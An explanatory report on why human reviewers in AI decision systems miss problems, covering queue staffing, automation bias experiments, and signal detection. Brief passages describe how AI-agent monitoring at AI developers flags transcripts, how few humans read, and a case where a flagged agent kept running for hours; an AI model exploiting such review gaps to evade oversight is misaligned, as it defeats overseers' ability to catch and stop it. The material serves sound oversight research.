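# Human reviewer error and escalation staffing in human-in-the-loop AI decision systems

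## What does a human reviewer do in an automated decision system, and where can review fail?

Banks, insurers, online platforms and public agencies use software to score far more cases than their staff could read, including card payments that may be fraudulent, posts that may break a platform's rules, claims for medical treatment and applications for benefits. Many of them keep a person in the process. A human-in-the-loop system, broadly defined, is an automated system in which a person reviews some or all outputs before they take effect, or can step in while the system runs. The reviewer is the person who judges a case or recommendation that the system passes on.

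AI agents, newer systems that carry out a task over many steps with little instruction, also rely on people. Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, review fails when the reviewer never reaches a dangerous case, or reads it and lets it pass.

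### One case, from score to action

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chatbot, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) gives every conversation a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a threat of violence. A user writes that he is going to hurt a colleague, and names her. The classifier scores the conversation at 0.93. The company has set a threshold of 0.80, above which the software raises a flag, or alert, to signal that a case needs human attention. The conversation therefore joins the backlog of flagged cases waiting for a reviewer.

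The next morning, a reviewer opens the flagged conversation. She has little more than its text to determine whether the man is venting, drafting a short story or planning an assault. She can close the flag, suspend the account or escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more time, expertise or authority. Escalation has its own threshold, usually a written standard for how credible and imminent the danger must be. A senior colleague may then make a referral, which means escalating the case to an outside authority such as the police. An override is any decision by the reviewer that departs from the software's recommendation.

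Both the software and the people can make false positives, where they treat a harmless case as a problem, and false negatives, where they treat a problem as harmless. The consequences depend on the stage. A false positive from the classifier takes a reviewer a few minutes to read, while one from the senior colleague can send police to the home of someone who was writing fiction. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more threats but also sends more harmless conversations to the reviewers.

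The fraction of flags that are real also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that contain the problem. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of conversations that contain a threat and 1% of those that don't. If one conversation in a hundred contains a threat, nearly half of the flags are real. If only one in ten thousand does, fewer than one in a hundred of the same classifier's flags are real.

### Three places to put the reviewer

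The chatbot company uses flag review, in which reviewers read only the cases that the software has flagged. They can correct the classifier's false positives but not its false negatives, because nobody reads the conversations that score below the threshold.

Other organisations require a person to approve every recommendation. For example, a judge decides on parole after receiving a risk score, and a programmer approves each command before an AI coding agent runs it. In principle a person sees every mistake, but there may be a great many requests to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who answer prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve.

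A human supervisor, such as the safety driver in a self-driving test car, watches a system that runs by itself and intervenes when something looks wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, describes the crash in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and says US investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to make sure the driver was watching.

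These arrangements can be told apart by what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a "gate", because no decision comes out without that person's input, and the supervisor a "switch", because the system carries on by default and the person can only divert it. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the gate, a narrower use than the common one. Flag review can be either. If a benefits office holds a flagged application until someone has checked it, the reviewer is a gate, and a backlog makes a family wait for its money. The chatbot company's reviewer is a switch, because the user can go on planning while the flag sits in the queue.

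Many organisations also audit their logs every week or month. Baum and Laux treat this as a slower kind of switch, which can change how the system handles later cases but comes too late to change those already logged. Organisations can also combine these arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing by stakes, with a person approving individual decisions only above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable. It recommends this because approval gives the strongest control but is also the slowest arrangement, and turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises.

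### The four links

Flag review can stop a real threat only if the software flags the case, a reviewer reads it in time and recognises the threat, and someone then acts on it.

Human review begins after a case is flagged, and some errors leave nothing in the file to flag. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on applications for US food benefits. In the simulation, software can detect a wage that a caseworker entered incorrectly, because the payslip is in the file, but it can't detect income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

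Timely review depends partly on how many flags reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles the AI developer Anthropic's published figures on how it monitors AI agents working inside the company. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Further software filters and summarises these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The filter in such a system adds another point of failure, because if it drops a threat, no person sees it, just as if it had never been flagged.

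Recognition is harder to observe from outside. Gaube and colleagues split it into parts. The telling detail has to be available to the reviewer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A failure at any of these steps looks the same in the records, as a flag that somebody opened and closed. The reviewer's own confidence isn't much of a guide either. In a controlled study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed them.

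A reviewer who has seen a problem may still lack the power, time or backing to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, they were overworked, poorly trained and had no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Acting can also take a long time. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed and Pistillo and colleagues describe, monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

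### A worked example

Each link has a probability, and each probability is conditional on the link before it: the reading rate counts only flagged threats, the recognition rate only threats that a reviewer has read in time. Probabilities of this kind multiply. With the vertical bar standing for "given that",

P(stopped) = P(flagged) × P(read in time | flagged) × P(recognised | read in time) × P(acted on | recognised).

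Suppose the chatbot company handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a real threat. The rates in this example are invented. The classifier flags 90 of the threats (90%) and 9,999 of the other 999,900 conversations (1%), for a total of 10,089 flags. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes about 1,009 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. Only one flag in 112 is a real threat, so a reviewer spends about eleven hours reading for each one.

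The company cannot spare 25 reviewers, and its staff read half of the flags in time. They recognise 80% of the threats in those flags, and someone acts on 90% of the threats they recognise.

| Link | Share that gets through | Threats remaining | Threats lost at this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags the threat | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| A reviewer reads it in time | 50% | 45 | 45 |
| The reviewer recognises it | 80% | 36 | 9 |
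| Someone acts on it | 90% | about 32 | about 4 |

The company stops about 32 threats in 100, although three of its four links work at least 80% of the time.

If it has money to repair only one link, it gains most by making sure reviewers read every flag in time, which raises the number of threats stopped from 32 to about 65. Reviewers who recognise every threat they read would raise it to about 40, and a perfect classifier, one that flags all 100 threats, would raise it to 36. Bringing a link up to 100% divides the final result by the link's old rate, so repairing a link that works half the time doubles the number stopped, and repairing one that works nine times in ten adds a ninth.

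The figure of 36 for a "perfect" classifier assumes that the false positives continue. If the classifier also raised no false alarms, it would produce only 100 flags, which would take ten hours to read. There would be no backlog, and the company would stop 72 threats. Raising the threshold would also help. Suppose the classifier then flagged only 80% of the threats and 0.5% of the rest. That would leave about 5,080 flags, almost exactly the number that the staff were managing to read before. The company would now stop about 57 threats, far more than before, even though the classifier would be less sensitive. However, 20 threats would never reach a reviewer, and the company would have no record of having missed them.

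The table also leaves out harmless people who get flagged. Reviewers read about 5,000 false positives in this example. If they mistake 1% of those for threats, and someone acts on 90% of the mistakes, the company takes action against 45 people who threatened nobody, more than the 32 it rightly stops.

Conditions in real systems can be much more favorable than this. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, software flags 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check, so with unlimited staff time, 64% of detectable errors are corrected. The reviewers' job is also very different from that of the chatbot staff, because the simulation limits false flags so that four in five flags are genuine. The flagging and correction rates are assumptions, and the simulation treats each flag and each correction as independent of the others.

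Such calculations mislead most often when they assume independence. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a pipeline for automated research reviews, notes that ten stages at 95% accuracy each would give only about 60% from end to end if errors were independent. It adds that this substantially overstates the problem for its own pipeline, partly because people correct errors along the way. The four-link formula does not require independence, but it does require the right conditional rates. A recognition rate measured on a mixed set of test cases may be wrong for flagged threats, which are probably the more blatant ones. The company may also have several chances to stop the same man. If he has three threatening conversations, each with a 32% chance of leading to action, it would stop him about 69% of the time, provided the chances were independent. They seldom will be, since phrasing that gets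 past the classifier or the reviewer once may well do so again.

### How the links affect one another

The example changed one rate while holding the other three fixed, but in a real review team the rates affect one another. The company could read every flag without hiring anyone by allowing three minutes for each instead of six. If recognition stayed at 80%, it would stop 65 threats. If the hurry cut recognition to 60%, it would stop 49. At 40% it would stop 32, the same number as when it left half the flags unread, and its staff would be tired. Below 40%, it would stop fewer threats than if it had left half the flags unread.

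Reviewers commonly work under this kind of time pressure. The EDPS notes that content moderators often have to judge a flagged post within seconds. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. These were small design workshops that recorded how people worked and felt, and they did not set out to measure how much accuracy falls at a faster pace. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise warns that review gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. It is plausible that rushing makes review less accurate, but the size of the effect will differ from task to task, and a company would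 have to measure it on its own cases.

How the software flags a case also affects whether the reviewer recognizes a problem. Chohlas-Wood assumes that when the software points to a specific discrepancy, a reviewer needs five minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. A reviewer who has only a risk score for the whole case has to search, and the simulation allows ten minutes for each part of the file and a 50% chance of success. Largely for that reason, review guided by risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as review that combines the scores with specific flags.

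Poor recognition can in turn lengthen the queue. *READY or Not* (2026) examines AI agents that must reach a set level of reliability and hand a case to a person when their confidence is low. Reducing the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points. It also limited reliability to at most 77.5% under any policy that let the agent handle some cases alone. Small changes in workload can have large effects on staffing needs and waiting times.

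### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discussed chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them whatever the designers can't work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs to be more skilled than usual because something has already gone wrong.

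She thought another irony was more serious. The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and now it asks the operator to check the machine's work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether a result looks acceptable, and has little basis for that judgment. This leaves the reviewer inclined to go along with the machine, a tendency that is the starting point for research on automation bias.

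Bainbridge based her paper's argument on other people's studies and on experience of industrial plants, and ran no experiment for it. Her closing remark that people are less effective under time pressure is also a judgement, and she gives no figure for it. Parts of the argument fit flag review loosely, since a reviewer with 10,089 flags to read is not watching a screen where little happens. But her point that a more experienced colleague, called in when an operator cannot handle a fault, can take over only with up-to-date knowledge and skill applies directly to escalation. A senior reviewer who sees one real threat a month is in much the same position.

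## Why do reviewers accept wrong recommendations from a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation.

The chatbot company's reviewer could make either error. Suppose the company's software also summarizes each flagged conversation. If the summary leaves out the sentence in which the man names his colleague, and the reviewer closes the flag without opening the original, she makes an omission error. If the software labels the conversation as fiction, and she accepts the label even though the man has given tomorrow's date and the colleague's address, she makes a commission error.

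Complacency means checking less because a machine seems to be handling the job, as the reviewer who never opened the conversation did. A reviewer who reads the address and still believes the label makes a different mistake, because she has seen all the information she needed but discounted it.

### Justified trust

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation without being biased. Suppose the software is right in 94% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is right in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The software is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.94 × 0.20 = 18.8% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.06 × 0.80 = 4.8%. When they disagree, the software is right about four times in five. A reviewer who always accepts the software's answer will therefore accept some wrong recommendations but make fewer mistakes than one who always keeps her own.

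Her deference becomes a bias when she ignores evidence that should change those odds, such as the address in the conversation. To test for automation bias, researchers therefore have to give people evidence that contradicts the machine's recommendation and show that they could have used it.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

The best-known experiment of this kind is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in total. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and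 told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

At six events the aid stayed silent. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. At six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of those six, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them. (The report's discussion also gives 65% as the students' accuracy on the six silent events, but 2.44 misses leave 59%.)

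Students who used the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for the others, because it helped them with the events it announced correctly. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would have installed the aid and had no reason to notice the new errors.

The students did not overrate the aid, either. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed it. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors, and the correlation with commission errors, 0.66, was the highest in the study. However, the students answered the questionnaire afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done. According to the report's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave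 more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, which is the opposite of the conclusion in the report's text.

Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine because of the message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and found that, when describing their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer's account of what she checked may be no more reliable.

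### Effort, habit, anchoring and authority

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which probably work together. The simplest is that checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and relying on a machine that is nearly always right is a very good one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check independently.

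People also make less effort when they share a task, and Skitka suggests they treat the computer as a teammate. In a second experiment, her group compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second person was there partly to watch for problems, but the pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students working alone.

A run of correct outputs makes checking seem even less worthwhile. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), again using simulated flight tasks, compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability kept changing. People were much worse at catching the automation's failures when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared when they had other tasks to do as well, but they monitored efficiently when that was their only job. This suggests complacency is partly a way of dividing attention. Someone with three things to watch will give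 the least attention to whichever has been reliable, which is often sensible but can lead them to miss its failures.

Anchoring is the tendency for a final judgement to stay close to the first answer a person saw. It can affect even careful reviewers, because the first answer influences where they look and what they count as support. A reviewer who sees the label "fiction" before reading a conversation will probably notice the parts that sound like a story.

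The fourth explanation is authority. People may assume that the computer knows more than they do, particularly if their employer has paid for it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents re-rated mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any change. When they changed the rating itself, their reasons were fairly evenly spread, and some said that the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

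### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

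| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. Part of each fall comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

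A later mammography study tracked where readers looked. When the AI wrongly treated a cancer case as clear, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39% instead of 71%, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to observing complacency directly, and it shows how an omission error can develop when the AI flags nothing and the expert looks less carefully.

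Experience seems to offer more protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so one unusual person could have changed the pattern, and the study does not contradict Dratsch's finding that experts are vulnerable too. The tasks also differ, because an expert can inspect a marked spot on a scan and dismiss it, whereas a suggested BI-RADS rating summarises the whole image without marking a spot to check.

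Reviewers who benefit most from a machine's correct advice may also be the most easily misled when it is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less-experienced physicians diagnose better but did not help specialists. Much of that improvement disappeared when the lists were biased. An organisation that staffs its review desk with juniors because the software will support them is therefore relying on the software to be right.

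### Doctors with wrong advice from a chatbot

A language model gives its recommendation in fluent prose, usually with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. The newer experiments show how doctors respond to such advice, though few compare this with how they respond to a bare score or label.

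*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Blinded assessors graded each physician's reasoning.

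Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the gap came entirely from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the gap may have been larger for those who read the flawed advice.

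This trial compared flawed advice with sound advice and, like the mammography table, had no group that worked without advice. Even a physician who followed every correct recommendation and rejected every wrong one would have done worse in the flawed group, because she received less help. The trial therefore shows that errors in the advice affected diagnoses despite 20 hours of training, but not how much of the loss came from deference. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that some of it did. Wrong AI advice made those professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

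A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw a rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Some of the physicians were evidently capable of better answers but needed to know which recommendations to doubt.

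### A citation that seems to support the answer

To separate deference from lost help, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and gave a final answer.

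The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on CORA selectively. They associate automation bias with blanket deference, which would have pushed the second figure towards zero. That sets a very high bar for bias. When CORA wrongly contradicted a correct answer, the physicians gave up that answer in about a third of cases, which would matter to an organisation that employed them to catch its software's mistakes.

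The averages also conceal a large difference that depends on the citations.

| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong, and switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Was right, and kept that answer against CORA's wrong one | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians nearly always rejected a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but most accepted it when they thought a source backed it. Paying attention to the citations was still reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where a majority of physicians judged at least one source supportive, compared with 65.8% of the others.

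The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomly assign physicians to see good or bad citations. A physician who had already decided that CORA was right may have been more inclined to see support in the source.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

The obvious safeguard is to give reviewers time to investigate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people investigate. Their paper is part of research on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers told participants in both studies that the AI was correct most of the time, but not always.

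In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for several minutes, and answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by copying those direct answers.

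Questioning the chatbot, GPT-3.5, on average made participants believe its answer more, even when it was wrong. The odds they gave to its answer rose by a factor of about 2.2 when it was wrong, compared with about 4.5 when it was right. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the chatbot had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, the participant had caught it in a contradiction, worked out the right answer by asking in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions will not work against a system whose wrong answers are consistent.

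The second study let participants check the answers much more thoroughly. The researchers paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 a question for 48 questions of the same kind. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and then gave a third. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. After their research, the participants were right 74% of the time. The half who had also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4, were right 73% of the time.

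Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, though confidence rose less than it did for right answers. This happened even in the second wave, when participants could earn a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have counted each confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. For example, a typical answer about a translation makes a claim about every word. Someone who looks up four words and finds that GPT-4 was right about them becomes surer of the whole answer, although the error may be in the fifth.

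Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, would explain this. A simpler explanation is that the online material on the questions that misled GPT-4 may itself be misleading, so a person who had never seen GPT-4's answer might have been misled too. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI scored 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores were far more spread out. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the machine's answer pulls weak and strong reviewers alike towards the machine's own accuracy. If so, showing the answer would improve the decisions of a company's worst reviewers but worsen those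 of its best.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot did worse than those who didn't. Some of the success could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and copying the chatbot when they didn't. Such trust is justified, and the strategy works as long as people know things the machine doesn't, but it can't catch the machine's error on a question the person knows nothing about.

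### How often does it happen?

Published rates of automation bias range from a few per cent to well over half, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers chose to count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, which the study reports as a rate of about 7%. The 560 include all the assessments in which this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If Chanda and colleagues had counted in the same way, their physicians' 17 surrendered answers in 736 decisions would have given a rate of 2%, rather than 35% of the 48 decisions where surrender was possible.

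The 2% measures how much damage the bias did in that sample, and it will shrink if the software improves. For a calculation such as the chatbot company's recognition rate, the number to use is the 35%, which shows how much protection the person provides when the software is wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, uses a third measure, the number of answers that match the AI's wrong suggestion. On its own, this count also includes mistakes the residents would have made without the AI.

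The pathology study also compared assessments made with and without time pressure. The share of overturned judgements was about 7% in both conditions, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under pressure. Too few cases remained for a formal statistical test, so these results describe only this sample. They suggest that time pressure can make errors larger without making them more frequent.

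### When people do not defer

Some experiments find no special deference to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) compared how far people in the Netherlands followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found no greater willingness to follow the algorithm. People were readier to follow advice from either source when it matched a group stereotype about the person being assessed, a pattern called selective adherence. The pattern did not reappear when they repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

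Their result is compatible with the flight simulator result because the two experiments made different comparisons. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an automated adviser with people who had none, and showed that people let the adviser's mistakes through. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an automated adviser with a human expert. If people are equally swayed by both, part of the bias may not be specific to automation, but reviewers will still pass on the machine's mistakes. Selective adherence is a separate problem because staff at a benefits office could overrule the software often enough on average while still accepting wrong recommendations about precisely those claimants they already expect the worst of.

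Other research finds outright distrust. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice, as the opposite of automation bias. The classic demonstration is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). People who had watched an algorithm forecast and make mistakes became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

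Whether people see the mistakes may explain much of the difference. Dietvorst's participants learned how the forecasts turned out. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating in an experiment usually moves on to the next image without learning it was wrong, so she keeps trusting the machine. The decisions also differ. Choosing a forecaster in advance is a judgement about the machine in general, while a reviewer decides case by case, with a recommendation already in front of her, and disagreeing takes extra time. The two judgements can conflict, as they did for Skitka's students, who thought poorly of the aid but still obeyed it.

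One reviewer can have both problems. At the chatbot company, only one flag in 112 is a real threat, so the reviewer sees false positives all day and may learn to take the classifier's alarms lightly. But she never sees the threats it misses, so she has no comparable reason to doubt the classifier when it flags nothing. Separate experiments have tested how people perform when real problems are this rare.

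### From the laboratory to the review desk

Most of these experiments contain far more machine errors than a working reviewer would meet. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, the chatbots in the *Confirmation bias* studies in a quarter, and the altered recommendations in Pakistan in half. Researchers need frequent errors to get usable data from small groups. It is unclear whether this makes reviewers in the experiments more or less likely to accept a wrong recommendation than reviewers at work. Rarer errors mean longer runs of correct output, which should encourage complacency. But a reviewer who uses the same software for months, rather than the roughly 67 minutes Skitka's students had, may learn its typical mistakes if somebody tells her when it was wrong.

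The people and the stakes differ too. A student who misses a gauge loses nothing, and a physician diagnosing a fictitious patient knows that nobody will be harmed. The evidence is mixed on whether professionals take more care when they must answer for the outcome. When Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable their pilots were, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after the fact, and careful people may be more inclined to feel responsible.

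The experiments also leave out pressure from employers. No manager in these studies discouraged disagreement, as some did in Poland's employment service, and no participant had thousands of other cases waiting. A working reviewer may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong because overriding it means filling in a form and defending herself at a meeting, and better judgement would not solve that problem.

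An organisation cannot tell from its agreement rate alone whether reviewers are catching the machine's mistakes. If they accept 97% of recommendations, the software may be right 97% of the time, or the reviewers may be accepting them without checking. To find out, the organisation needs to know which recommendations were wrong and what the reviewers thought of those cases before they saw the machine's answer. When the software flags someone as a threat, it is often impossible to learn whether the recommendation was wrong. Radiologists can eventually compare a mammogram with a biopsy, but if a company suspends a man's account and nothing happens, nobody learns whether he was dangerous.

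## Why do reviewers miss rare problems in long queues?

The chatbot company's reviewer reads about 111 harmless conversations for every real threat. She may overlook a threat because her attention has drifted during a long shift, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. She may miss it because threats are so rare that she has stopped expecting them, which is the prevalence effect. Or she may close the flag almost unread because nearly every earlier flag was false, which hospital researchers call alert fatigue. These effects often occur together, but they need different remedies. A break may restore her attention, but it won't make threats more common or the classifier more accurate.

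### Ability and willingness

A reviewer may miss threats because she can't tell them from harmless conversations, or because she can tell them apart quite well but wants a lot of evidence before she calls anything a threat. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, measures these two causes separately.

Suppose every conversation gives her an impression of danger that she could score on a scale. The scores of harmless conversations form a bell curve around one average, and the scores of threats form a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures her ability to tell the cases apart. Her criterion, c, marks the score above which she calls a conversation a threat. It is neutral (c = 0) when it lies halfway between the averages, and higher values are stricter.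 If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

share of threats she catches = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless conversations she calls threats = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

With d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion, a reviewer catches 84% of threats (Φ(1)) and wrongly reports 16% of harmless conversations (Φ(−1)). If her criterion becomes one unit stricter, she catches only 50% of threats (Φ(0)) and wrongly reports 2% of harmless conversations (Φ(−2)). Her d′ is still 2, so she can tell the cases apart as well as before.

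A strict criterion can look like good work. Suppose she reads 1,000 flagged conversations, 10 of which contain a threat.

| Criterion | Threats caught | Harmless conversations called threats | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 8.4 of 10 | 157 of 990 | 159 |
| Stricter (c = 1) | 5 of 10 | 23 of 990 | 28 |
| Very strict (c = 2.3) | 1 of 10 | 0.5 of 990 | 9.5 |

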